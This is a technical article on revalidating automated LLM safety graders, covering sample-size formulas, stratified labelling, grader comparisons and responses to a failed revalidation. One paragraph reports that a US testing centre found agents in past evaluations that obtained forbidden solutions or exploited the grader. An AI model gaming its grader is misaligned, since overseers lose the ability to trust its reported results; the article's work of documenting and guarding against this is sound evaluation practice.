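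Using more computing didn't reliably reduce error. With a Gemma 4 grader, one method used 18.7 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and reached an average error of about 0.5. A larger version used 26.3 million tokens and did no better. The most efficient methods also differed between the two graders tested, so a team can't assume that another team's choice will suit its own grader.

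These figures leave out the biggest burden, which is obtaining human scores. The experiment supplied an accurate human score immediately after every turn, and a team with such scores wouldn't need an automated grader. If people label one output in 100, the system has to produce 2,000 outputs before the trigger has its 20 scores. A window of 20 scores can also cross the limit by chance, particularly when the software checks it after every new score.

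A false alarm is harmless if it only leads to an early revalidation. If it triggers an automatic rewrite of the grader, the team has to check the new grader on the frozen labelled set and, for a safety claim, on recent held-out labels as well.

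## How many human labels a revalidation needs

The number of labels needed depends on whether the team wants to measure a grader's sensitivity, show that it exceeds a minimum, or compare it with another grader's. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) finds no widely adopted method for deciding how many outputs people should review. But medical researchers have long used formulas to choose sample sizes for studies of diagnostic tests, and most of these formulas work for graders too.

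Sensitivity can be measured only on violations, so the total number of labels can be misleading. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for AI models that process audio, people labelled 500 responses to check the grader. They found 186 violations, of which the grader had missed three. *SARSteer* reports the false negative rate as 3 in 500, but the share of violations missed is 3 in 186, which gives a sensitivity of 0.984, with a 95% interval from about 0.95 to almost 1. The sample contained many violations partly because it included deliberate attacks on the models.

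### Measuring sensitivity to a chosen precision

To measure sensitivity to within a chosen margin, with 95% confidence, a team needs:

violations = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

The team has to guess the sensitivity in advance. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 139 violations. With 50 violations, the margin is about 0.08. Halving the margin quadruples the number needed, so measuring the same sensitivity to within 0.025 takes 554. A team with no idea of the sensitivity can plan for 0.5, the value that requires the most violations, and would need 385 for a margin of 0.05.

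The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed when sensitivity is close to 1. It gives 139 cases, while *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which gives advice on evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, lists 158 for the same precision. An exact interval, which doesn't rely on the formula's approximation, also needs about 158.

The same formula gives the sample size for specificity, with acceptable outputs in place of violations. Measuring a specificity of 0.97 to within 0.01 takes about 1,120 acceptable outputs, which are easy to find.

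### Passing with no misses

Some teams prefer a simpler test, in which the grader passes if it catches every violation in a small set. If the true sensitivity is s, the probability of catching all n violations is sⁿ. The set is large enough when a grader at the required sensitivity would have less than a 5% chance of passing:

violations = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(required sensitivity)

| Sensitivity to show | Violations, with no misses | A better grader's chance of passing |
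|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 23% if its sensitivity is 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 30% if its sensitivity is 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 22% if its sensitivity is 0.995 |

The 29-violation test rarely passes a bad grader, but it also fails most good ones. A grader needs a true sensitivity above 0.99 to have an 80% chance of passing. Allowing one miss raises the number of violations needed from 29 to 46, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 would still pass only 32% of the time.

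The 95% confidence applies only to a single attempt, which matters if a team whose good grader fails draws another 29 violations and tries again. A grader with a sensitivity of exactly 0.90 has a 4.7% chance of passing each attempt and a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

### Testing against a minimum

For a safety claim, the team needs to show that sensitivity is above the minimum the claim can tolerate, which was 0.78 in the earlier example of fewer than 20 violations per 10,000 outputs. The number of violations depends on that minimum (p₀), the sensitivity the team expects (p₁) and the two risks of error it accepts:

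violations = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The value 1.645 gives a grader whose sensitivity only equals the minimum at most a 5% chance of passing, and 0.842 gives a grader with the expected sensitivity an 80% chance. If the minimum is 0.78 and the expected sensitivity is 0.86, the team needs 149 violations, and the grader passes if it catches at least 125.

| True sensitivity | Violations needed to show more than 0.78 |
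|---|---|
| 0.82 | 631 |
| 0.86 | 149 |
| 0.90 | 61 |

The sample size depends most on the gap between the grader's true sensitivity and the minimum the claim requires, so a slightly looser claim can save a lot of labelling. If people have confirmed 15.6 flags per 10,000 outputs, claiming fewer than 22 violations per 10,000 instead of fewer than 20 lowers the minimum sensitivity from 0.78 to 0.71. The team then needs 48 violations to revalidate the grader instead of 149.

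Stricter error limits require more violations. Limiting the risk of a false pass to 2.5% instead of 5%, as many medical trials do, would take 191 violations. Keeping the 5% limit but giving a good grader a 90% chance of passing would take 199.

*Determining the sample size required* discusses how to compare medical implants with a fixed benchmark. It points out that an implant exactly as good as the benchmark would almost always fail the comparison, so it suggests accepting results that are worse than the benchmark by no more than a stated margin. That is reasonable if the benchmark describes typical good performance. But a minimum tolerable sensitivity is already the point where the claim becomes false, so the team shouldn't subtract another margin from it.

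### Finding enough violations

In a random sample, the number of outputs to label is the number of violations needed divided by the violation rate. If a system produces 24 violations per 10,000 outputs, as in the filter example, finding 149 violations takes about 62,000 labels. At two minutes per label, that is more than 2,000 hours of work.

Medical studies have the same problem with rare diseases. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, calculate that measuring a sensitivity of 0.90 to within 0.05 takes 692 patients if 20% have the condition. According to *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, if 5% have the condition, measuring a sensitivity of 0.50 with an interval 0.10 wide takes 8,040 people, but measuring a specificity of 0.95 with an interval of the same width takes only 99.

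Labelling only the outputs the grader flagged would find violations quickly, but not the ones the grader missed. Monti and colleagues warn of a similar bias in medicine, where studies that use biopsy as the reference include only patients whom doctors sent for a biopsy. Early studies of breast MRI in the 1990s selected patients this way and gave the method a reputation for low specificity that lasted a couple of decades.

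Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show how many errors can stay hidden among passed items. They built a keyword filter for toxic comments and ran it on about 1.7 million comments that already had human labels. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. Checking only the comments it removed would have shown that 58% were toxic, but would not have revealed the roughly 67,000 toxic comments it missed.

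Confirming every flag makes sensitivity only slightly easier to measure on its own. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.86, it reduces the number of passed outputs to label by only about a seventh, because most of the uncertainty comes from the misses. Dividing the passed outputs by risk and sampling the riskier group more heavily saves more labels.

Suppose a system has produced 100,000 outputs with 240 violations, and the grader has caught 156 of the violations. The team labels every flagged output, a quarter of the passed outputs that look risky, and a tenth of the other passed outputs. To estimate the total number of violations, the team counts each one found in these groups as one, four and ten violations, respectively.

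| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 256 | 256 | 156 | 1 | 156 |
| Passed, higher risk | 4,744 | 1,186 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Passed, lower risk | 95,000 | 9,500 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The estimated sensitivity is 156 ÷ (156 + 64 + 20), or 0.65, with an interval from roughly 0.56 to 0.77. A random sample of the same size, about 10,900 labels, would give an interval from roughly 0.48 to 0.82. Only the weighted design shows that the grader's sensitivity is below the minimum of 0.78.

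Without the weights, a failing grader would seem to pass easily. It caught 156 of the 174 violations that people found, so the unweighted figure is 0.90. The formulas in the previous sections assume that every violation has the same chance of selection, so 149 violations from a weighted sample are usually less informative than 149 from a random one.

Most of the labels still go to the lower-risk group because it is so large. If the team labelled only 950 of its outputs, each violation found there would count as 100. The sample would usually contain no violations, and the estimate would be about 0.71, but a single violation would lower it to 0.49. Skipping the group would mean assuming that it contains no violations.

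### Choosing the risk groups

A team can sort outputs into risk groups by topic, user reports or another model's score. The grader's own score is less useful because its worst misses are violations it scores as safe. A second grader from the same model family may well miss the same violations and put them in the lower-risk group. That wouldn't bias the estimate, since people still decide what counts as a violation, but it would waste labels.

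Wei and colleagues recommend using a classifier's scores to divide the items into groups of equal size. People label a small pilot sample from each group, then use the remaining labels where the pilot results vary most. Of the comments the keyword filter passed, 4.1% were toxic. A random sample would need about 2,250 labels to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value. The best grouped designs needed up to half as many, but the worst were no better than random sampling.

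*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a tool that had to find the rare paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. The paper compared random sampling with taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups, repeating each method 1,000 times. The spread of the sensitivity estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with sampling by score group.

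Within each group, a team can also sample more heavily from the items the grader is most likely to have got wrong. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this for measuring a classifier's overall error rate. With 100 labels on a handwritten-digit dataset, the method's average squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling because the risk score used to predict errors was poor, while adding groups made it 1.65 times as efficient. On another digit dataset, grouping reduced the advantage. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro conclude that no such design is guaranteed to help if the risk score is bad enough.

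### Comparing two graders

When the grader changes, the team can compare both versions on the same labelled violations with McNemar's test. Because the test uses only the violations on which the verdicts differ, the number needed depends on how common these are. If d is their share and f is the fall in sensitivity to detect, the team needs:

violations = [1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − f²)]² ÷ f²

Suppose sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and the old and new graders disagree on 12% of violations. The new grader then misses 8.5% of violations that the old one caught and catches 3.5% that the old one missed. The team needs about 375 violations to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level.

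*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the lower limit on the share of differing verdicts as the difference between the two sensitivities, here 5%. The upper limit, here 22%, applies if the two graders' errors are unrelated.

| Share of verdicts that differ | Violations needed to detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 155 |
| 12% | 375 |
| 22% | 689 |

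If the team tested each grader on its own set of violations, it would need about 683 in each set, or 1,366 in all. Using one set for both saves about half of the labels even if the graders' errors are unrelated, and much more if the graders tend to make the same mistakes.

Many graders' verdicts vary randomly between runs, so it is unrealistic to expect a very low share of them to differ. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about medical images, rerunning the same grader with the same rubric changed 5.5% of its verdicts. A real change in the grader would add to that share.

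Medical researchers often have to guess how much two tests will agree. In *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017) use the example of a trial that aimed to raise sensitivity for pancreatic cancer from 81% to 90% by adding a scan to the standard tests. The trial needed between 186 and 598 patients, depending on the agreement. They recommend measuring agreement partway through and recalculating the sample size. They warn against putting the early figure straight into the formula, because slightly different data would have given a negative number of patients.

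AI teams can avoid most of this guesswork by running both graders on the violations in the frozen labelled set. If the set is too small, they will then know roughly how many more violations to collect. They should also choose the version of the test in advance. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions need noticeably more data than the alternatives.

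### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose an old grader catches 90 of 100 violations and a new one catches 85 of the same 100. The new one misses nine that the old one caught and catches four that the old one missed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.17, so the difference isn't significant. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 2, so the data are consistent both with no loss and with a loss large enough to invalidate the safety claim.

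Medical researchers have often concluded that treatments are equivalent because a test found no significant difference between them. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on methods for comparing hospitals, cites a review of 88 studies that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments. Researchers made this mistake in 59 of them, and only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

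For a new grader, this limit, or margin, is the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity. If the two graders are in fact equally sensitive, the number of violations needed to rule out a larger loss is approximately:

violations = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ margin²

If the old and new graders differ on 12% of verdicts and the margin is 0.05, the team needs 297 human labels when the new grader is as good as the old one. If the new grader is really worse by 0.02, the team needs about 820, because the true loss is only 0.03 below the margin.

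The margin should follow from the safety claim. If the claim requires a sensitivity of at least 0.78 and the old grader's is 0.86, the new grader can lose at most 0.08, and showing that it hasn't lost more takes 116 violations. But 0.86 is an estimate. If the lower end of its interval is 0.82, the margin shrinks to 0.04 and the number of violations needed rises to 464. Any sensitivity lost in earlier changes to the grader also uses up part of the margin.

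It is easy to choose a convenient margin after seeing the results. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of how medical journals report such studies, quotes guidance that researchers should specify the margin and preferably justify it on clinical grounds. The equivalent for a grader is a written calculation of the margin from the minimum tolerable sensitivity, dated before the test.

A team that didn't set a margin can still report the largest loss that its data do not rule out. Zhang and Yang did this for several null results. When they gave old and new graders the same facts, they reported that the data ruled out an effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more. In the example with 100 violations, the data rule out a loss of more than about 11 points, with 95% confidence. A reader who knows the minimum sensitivity can decide whether a loss of up to 11 points is acceptable.

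### Repeated prompts

The formulas treat each violation as separate evidence, but test sets often contain many replies to the same prompt. If a grader misses one violation in reply to a prompt, it will probably miss similar ones. The effective number of violations is:

effective number = violations ÷ [1 + (replies per prompt − 1) × correlation]

The correlation measures how similar the grader's results are for replies to the same prompt, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 150 violations come from 30 prompts with five replies each, and the correlation is 0.5, they provide only as much information as 50 independent violations, far fewer than the 149 required.

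When calculating an interval by repeatedly resampling the data, the team should resample whole prompts. Zhang and Yang similarly kept all of a proposal's scores together. Running the grader several times on one output adds no evidence about other outputs. Fiedler ran one grader five times per question and averaged the results before calculating the uncertainty, because counting each run as a separate question would have given the grader's verdicts too much weight.

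### Disagreement among labellers

Human labelling mistakes matter most among outputs the grader passed, where real violations are very rare. In the weighted example, suppose labellers wrongly mark one in 1,000 acceptable outputs as a violation. They would report nine or ten false misses among the 9,500 lower-risk outputs. At a weight of 10, these would count as about 95 misses, more than the 84 real ones, and the estimated sensitivity would fall from 0.65 to about 0.47.

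A second, independent review of every apparent miss would remove most of these errors, and it takes little time because there are so few apparent misses. It doesn't find violations that the first labeller overlooked, so the team should also have a second person read some of the outputs that the first labeller judged acceptable.

The rule for settling disagreements between labelers can also change the number of violations. Wei and colleagues used comments that at least ten people had each labeled, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them said it was. Requiring a larger share makes violations rarer and probably more blatant, which would tend to make a grader look more sensitive. Results from two revalidations are comparable only if both used the same rule.

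### Separate kinds of harm

An average can hide a grader's weakness on one kind of harm. Kim cites a study in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

If a claim covers five kinds of harm separately, each with a minimum sensitivity of 0.78 and an expected sensitivity of 0.86, the team needs 149 violations of each kind, or 745 in all. But a grader with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes 254 violations of each kind, or 1,270 in all. (The 5% limit on false passes needs no correction, because a bad grader must pass every test.) Few teams can collect that many, so they may have to make separate claims only for the most serious harms and an average claim for the rest.

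### Stopping early

A team can often use fewer labels by checking the results as they arrive, but it needs a test that accounts for repeated checks, similar to the betting-based test Li used for monitoring.

To test whether a grader's sensitivity is above 0.78 when the team expects 0.86, the team starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.86 ÷ 0.78, or 1.103, for every violation the grader catches, and by 0.14 ÷ 0.22, or 0.636, for every one it misses. The grader passes if the score reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 0.2. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.78 or less then has at most a 5% chance of passing, and one with a sensitivity of 0.86 has at most a 20% chance of failing, however often the team checks the score.

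The earliest possible pass comes after 31 catches in a row, and the earliest failure after four misses in a row. On average the test takes roughly 110 violations if the sensitivity is 0.86 and 70 if it is 0.78, compared with 149 for the fixed test. Some runs take longer than 149, so the budget must allow for more. This simple version requires violations to arrive in random order and have equal chances of selection, so it doesn't work for a weighted sample.

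### Borrowing old labels

A team with 200 labelled violations from its last validation may want to combine them with a smaller new sample. This can be reasonable for a scheduled revalidation when nothing is known to have changed, but it is dangerous after a trigger that casts doubt on the old results.

Suppose the grader caught 172 of the 200 old violations, a sensitivity of 0.86. After the system changes, the grader catches 39 of 50 new violations, or 0.78. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the team combines the results and gets 211 out of 250, or 0.84. The lower confidence limit is about 0.80, which is above the minimum of 0.78, so the grader passes. But if its true sensitivity on the new system is 0.78, it should have failed. It passes because four-fifths of the violations in the combined sample come from the old system.

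Testing for a difference before combining the samples doesn't solve the problem, because 50 new violations are too few to detect a fall of 0.08. Some statisticians give old data less weight, for example by counting each old label as a quarter of a new one. In this example the old and new samples would then count equally, and the estimate would be 0.82, which is less biased but still well above 0.78.

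After a new model, a fine-tune or a filter, the team should exclude old labels from the sensitivity estimate. It can still use them for planning, for instance to identify which topics are likely to produce most of the misses.

Rerunning a new grader on a frozen labelled set isn't borrowing in this sense, because the grader's verdicts are new.

### The cost of a weak grader

Correcting a violation rate for the grader's errors takes more labels than measuring sensitivity alone. The correction divides by Youden's J, which multiplies random error in the flagged rate by 1 ÷ J and its variance by 1 ÷ J². If J falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the variance quadruples, and the team needs about four times as much data for the same precision.

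Lee and colleagues give a fuller formula that also includes the uncertainty in the two error rates. With violations as the positive class, it is:

variance = [f(1 − f) ÷ n + v² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁ + (1 − v)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀] ÷ J²

Here f is the flagged rate among n outputs, v is the violation rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled violations and acceptable outputs. All three terms are divided by J². For the grader whose J was 0.53 on one model's biology answers and 0.18 on another's, the drop in J alone would make the variance eight to nine times as large.

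Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.97 grades 100,000 outputs, of which 1% are violations. The team has labelled 149 violations and 1,000 acceptable outputs to estimate those two figures. The corrected violation rate would be 1%, plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, which is almost useless. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. If people check the flagged outputs instead, the result no longer depends on specificity, and the same 149 violations give a margin of about 0.09 percentage points.

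The best way to divide labels between violations and acceptable outputs therefore depends on the purpose. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten outputs of each kind, then dividing the rest to make the interval for the corrected rate as short as possible. In this example, that would mean about 49 acceptable outputs for each violation. A team that needs to show a minimum sensitivity should do the reverse and concentrate on finding violations.

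Other methods start from the human labels and use the grader only to make the estimate more precise. Kim calculates that a study needing 200 human ratings without a grader would need only 65 if the grader rated 2,000 items and the squared correlation between the human and grader ratings were 0.70. At that correlation, the study would need at least 200 × (1 − 0.70), or 60, human ratings no matter how many items the grader rated.

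Dividing items into groups that the grader rates well or badly may save only a small share of the human ratings. In one of Kim's examples, the best division takes 94 ratings and a poor one takes 195. By Kim's formula, sampling both groups at the same rate takes about 101, so the best division saves only 7%.

The benefit is also smaller when violations are rare. For the grader with a J of 0.83 and a violation rate of 1%, the squared correlation is about 0.19, because most of its flags are false alarms. Even if the grader scored unlimited outputs, it would save less than a fifth of the human labels that a random sample needs.

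### Common rules of thumb

Many teams aim for about 100 labelled examples. If 24 in every 10,000 outputs are violations, a random sample of 100 will usually contain none. If half of the examples are violations, a measured sensitivity of 0.86 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, which is precise enough to detect a broken grader but not a moderate decline. If all 100 are violations, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.86 has a little more than an even chance of passing a test of whether its sensitivity is above 0.78. A target of 100 is useful if it refers to violations and the minimum sensitivity claimed is well below the grader's actual sensitivity.

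*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a much lower minimum of 15 human labels, below which its software reports no statistics. Arawjo describes this cut-off as only loosely based on simulations. The software stops working reliably below it, but reaching it does not make a safety claim credible. Even if all 15 labels were violations and the grader caught every one, the team could show only that sensitivity was above about 0.82.

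Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 0.1. But the estimated share of correct answers in that example is zero, so the interval can't extend below that and is unusually short. If the same grader had marked 50% of the answers correct instead of 30%, an interval of that width would require about 880 labels.

The calculation is still needed when the grader and people agree closely, though some evaluators skip it. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected grader scores produced false findings most often when agreement was "almost perfect" on many common measures. This is probably because such a grader adds little random noise, so a small consistent bias looks like a real difference. Arawjo also suggests using a grader to improve estimates if its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and considers it too poor to use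 below 0.2. By that rule, the grader with a J of 0.83 would be too poor for this purpose at a violation rate of 1%, although it catches 86% of violations and would be valuable for finding them.

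## What to do when a revalidation fails

A failed revalidation may show that the safety claim is false, or only that the developer can no longer support it. For example, the earlier claim of fewer than 20 violations per 10,000 outputs needs a grader sensitivity above 0.78. To pass, the grader has to catch at least 125 of 149 labelled violations. If it catches 97, its sensitivity is about 0.65 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.72), so the claim is almost certainly false. If it catches 120, its sensitivity is about 0.81 (0.73 to 0.86). The grader still fails, but the claim may be true, since this test fails a grader with a sensitivity of 0.86 one time in five. In that case, the developer needs more labels before deciding whether to change the grader.

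A team can agree more easily on how to respond to a failure before anyone knows the result. Federal rules (eCFR) require US laboratories to describe the corrective action for failed controls in their procedure manuals, and an AI team can do the same in its revalidation plan.

### Finding the cause

The simplest faults are worth ruling out first. *Corrected results*, from the small guitar benchmark FretBench, describes a parser that dropped the sharp sign from every note, so that F# became F. Two of the reference answers were also wrong, which a team that stopped at the parser bug would have missed. After the repairs, models with downloadable weights held the top eight places.

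If the parser works, the team makes three comparisons:

1. It runs the current grader on the frozen labelled set and compares the verdicts with those from the last validation. If the old grader is still available, the team reruns that too, to see how much its verdicts vary by chance.
2. It compares the grader's sensitivity on the frozen set with its sensitivity on the fresh labelled sample.
3. It has people label some of the old outputs again without seeing the stored labels.

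| Sensitivity on the frozen set | Sensitivity on the fresh sample | New labels for old outputs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Lower | Match the stored labels | The graded system or its users changed |
| Lower | Lower | Match the stored labels | The grader changed, and perhaps the system too |
| Lower | Unchanged | Match the stored labels | The grader got worse at violations that are now rare |
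| Unchanged | Lower | Differ from the stored labels | The labelling guide or the labellers changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Match the stored labels | The minimum rose, for instance because people confirmed more flags |

The relabelling matters because the other two comparisons depend on the labels.

If both the grader and the system have changed, running the old grader on the fresh sample helps to separate the effects. Suppose the old grader catches 86% of violations in the frozen set and 75% in the fresh sample, while the new one catches 80% and 66%. Of the 20-point fall from 86% to 66%, the system change accounts for the 11 points between 86% and 75%, and the change of grader accounts for the other 9. This split is approximate, because the gap between the graders is 9 points on the fresh sample but only 6 on the frozen set.

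### Which published results are in doubt

By default, every result since the last successful validation is in doubt, as in the laboratories' look-back rule. A team can shorten that period only if it has evidence of when the problem began. The date of a monitoring alarm is not enough, because the problem may have begun earlier. In Li's experiments with a stricter grader prompt, the alarm typically came 370 items after the change for chatbot answers and 205 items after it for summaries.

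Suppose the grader in the filter example has the following history. The model itself doesn't change during this time.

| Date | Event | Response after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Grader passes with a sensitivity of 0.86 | None |
| 2 February | Developer reports about 100 violations per 10,000 outputs | Add a note |
| 10 March | New filter goes live | None |
| 1 April | Developer reports about 18 violations per 10,000 and claims fewer than 20 | Withdraw the claim and re-grade |
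| 20 April | Developer reports on a test with the filter switched off | Add a note |
| 1 June | Developer reports that the filter removed 82% of violations | Re-grade |
| 15 June | Grader fails with a sensitivity of 0.65 | Investigate |

The grader still scores 0.86 on the frozen set, so it hasn't changed. Its sensitivity is 0.65 on the stored outputs that the new filter lets through, which suggests the problem began on 10 March. That figure is based on only 24 violations, so the developer should also label a sample of stored outputs from just before that date. If the grader does well on these, the February result stands. The 20 April result also stands, because the filter didn't affect the outputs in that test. The developer can add a note to each result explaining that the grader later failed on filtered outputs and why the result is unaffected.

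The results of 1 April and 1 June both relied on a sensitivity of 0.86 for filtered outputs. The true figures are about 24 violations per 10,000 and a reduction of 76%. The same grader would return almost the same verdicts again, so re-grading requires a better grader or human graders.

If the developer couldn't explain the whole drop, the February result would remain in doubt too. The search should also cover decisions based on the affected results, such as approving a release, and other evaluations that used the same grader on filtered outputs.

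### Records that make re-grading possible

To re-grade a result, a team needs the stored outputs, the inputs that produced them, and a list of which outputs went into which published figure. To explain any difference from the original result, it also needs the grader's raw replies and verdicts, the human labels, and the versions of the grader, system and filter used at the time.

Some evaluation software keeps much of this automatically. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect can rescore a stored log without rerunning the graded model. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes two modes: the default adds the new scores beside the old ones, and the other replaces them. A team investigating a failure should keep the default, since overwriting the old scores would destroy the evidence of what changed. The log also records which model acted as grader, and UK AISI's *inspect score* explains how to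 substitute another.

Unreadable verdicts should be recorded separately, to help an investigator tell a broken grader from a worse system. Inspect's built-in model graders record them as grader failures and leave them out of the score, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. But if the graded model gives no answer in the required form, Inspect's answer-extracting scorers mark it incorrect.

Old logs can also reveal problems nobody was looking for at the time. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its past agent evaluations with a new transcript-analysis tool. It found that some agents had obtained solutions they shouldn't have had and others had exploited the grader.

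Meeting the legal minimum for record-keeping may not leave a developer enough outputs to re-grade. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, developers keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least 10 years after a model's release. But their reports need to include only five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, unless the EU's AI Office asks for more. Five samples are too few to re-estimate a violation rate. If a developer has deleted the outputs, perhaps to protect users' privacy, it can only correct the published estimate or withdraw it.

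### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-grade stored outputs | A better grader has passed on outputs of the same kind | Needs the original outputs |
| Correct the estimate | Only the total matters, and the new error rates fit the period | Individual verdicts stay wrong |
| Return to the old grader | A grader-side change caused the failure | The provider may have retired the model |
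| Add human review | The risky outputs are few enough to read | Misses in unread outputs remain |
| Withdraw the claim | Nothing else restores the evidence soon enough | Leaves a gap in the safety case |

In the worked example, correcting the estimate is the quickest remedy. At the new sensitivity, the confirmed flags imply 24 violations per 10,000, with a range of about 22 to 27. This is enough to justify withdrawing the claim that there are fewer than 20, but it doesn't identify the violations the grader missed.

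Converting old scores to a new grader's scale leaves most individual disagreements in place, as the upgrade from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 showed. Before conversion, the two models' selections of the top 30% of proposals had an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 means identical. Converting the old scores raised this to 0.83. Partial re-grading, in which Qwen 3.6 scored 80 to 150 proposals and a statistical model estimated the rest, raised it to between 0.90 and 0.94. For the Gemma upgrade, every conversion that Zhang and Yang tried did worse than leaving the scores alone.

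A small research project gives a real example of re-grading in Failure-First's *When Your Safety Grader Is Wrong*. The project used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to sort responses to attempted attacks into five categories, including full and partial compliance. When a colleague checked 20 cases with known answers, the grader was right on three. It gave 58% of all its verdicts as "partial". The project re-graded 20 stored responses, 14 by hand and six with another small model, and corrected a draft paper:

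| Measure of attack success | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 30% | 65% |
| Full or partial compliance | 100% | 85% |

The same fault had made one figure too low and the other too high, so nobody could have worked out the correction from the grader's accuracy alone. The re-grading is also uncertain. With so few responses, the 65% could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, and Failure-First reports no accuracy for the replacement grader. The project now rejects graders that score below 70% on a test of at least 20 examples. This rule would have rejected the original grader, but a grader that passes with 14 of 20 correct could have a true accuracy of 50%.

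If an upgrade made the grader worse, returning to the old version is sensible, provided that version passes revalidation on current outputs. This wouldn't help in the worked example, where the grader never changed.

Human review works best when the team knows where the misses are. In the earlier weighted sample of 100,000 outputs, an estimated 64 of the grader's 84 misses were among 4,744 higher-risk outputs that it had passed. Reading those 4,744 outputs would take about 158 hours at two minutes each. The grader and the reviewers together would then catch 220 of the 240 violations, or 92%.

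### The safety case in the meantime

As soon as a grader fails revalidation, the developer should mark the claims that depend on it as unsupported, even if it hopes to restore them within days. Other parts of the safety case can stand if they rest on different evidence. A failure doesn't mean that the system has become more dangerous. In the worked example, the claim was false even though the filter had cut violations from 100 to 24 per 10,000.

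The European Commission's code has developers list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. A grader sensitivity below the tolerable minimum could be one such condition. If one occurs, the developer's updated report must include a dated changelog explaining how and why the report changed. The developer must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days after the update is approved.

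Reasonable limits on use depend on the harm the claim was meant to rule out. If a shop's chatbot sometimes promises the wrong delivery date, the company can keep it running while people review the riskier outputs. But the company shouldn't expand to new groups of users, loosen the filter or approve a new version on the failed grader's verdicts. This is similar to a bank using a model before it has been validated, and it needs a deadline for the same reason.

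If the failed grader supplied the main evidence that a model won't help users build weapons, the developer should restrict access or return to an earlier version until it has new evidence. Under the code, developers that can't show a serious risk is acceptable must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### Running two graders side by side

When a team replaces a failed grader, the measured violation rate will probably jump even if the system stays the same. Running both graders on the same outputs for a while shows how much of the jump comes from the switch. This doubles the computing cost but adds few flags for people to confirm.

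Suppose the old grader and its replacement both catch 95% of blatant violations, but the replacement catches 80% of subtle ones, up from 50%. The table shows confirmed flags per 10,000 outputs.

| Outputs | Violations | Old grader | New grader | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 24 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 1.31 |
| Without the filter | 100 | 86 | 92 | 1.07 |

If the team runs the graders together in July, after the filter has gone live, it will find a ratio of about 1.31. It can use this ratio to adjust the figures for April and May, when the mix of violations was similar, but not for February. Multiplying February's 86 confirmed flags by 1.31 gives about 112, more than the 100 violations that existed. For that month, the team has to run the new grader on stored outputs.

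The overlap should last until the ratio is precise enough, which depends on the number of confirmed flags. With 100,000 filtered outputs, the old grader would find 156 violations and the new one 204. If the new grader finds every violation the old one does, the ratio is accurate to within about 0.1. The published chart should show both lines for the overlap so readers can see the size of the jump.

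### Retesting until the grader passes

Retesting a failed grader on new samples until it passes makes it more likely that an inadequate grader will be approved. Suppose a team passes any grader that catches at least 40 of 50 violations. A grader with a true sensitivity of 0.74, below the minimum of 0.78, has roughly a 20% chance of passing. If the team allows itself three attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the team then reports only the successful attempt, the result would look like proper evidence.

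Drug manufacturers call repeating a test until it passes "testing into compliance". According to GMP SOP, a site on manufacturing procedures, the US Food and Drug Administration describes the practice as objectionable in draft guidance. The site advises laboratories to decide in advance how many retests to allow and when testing must end.

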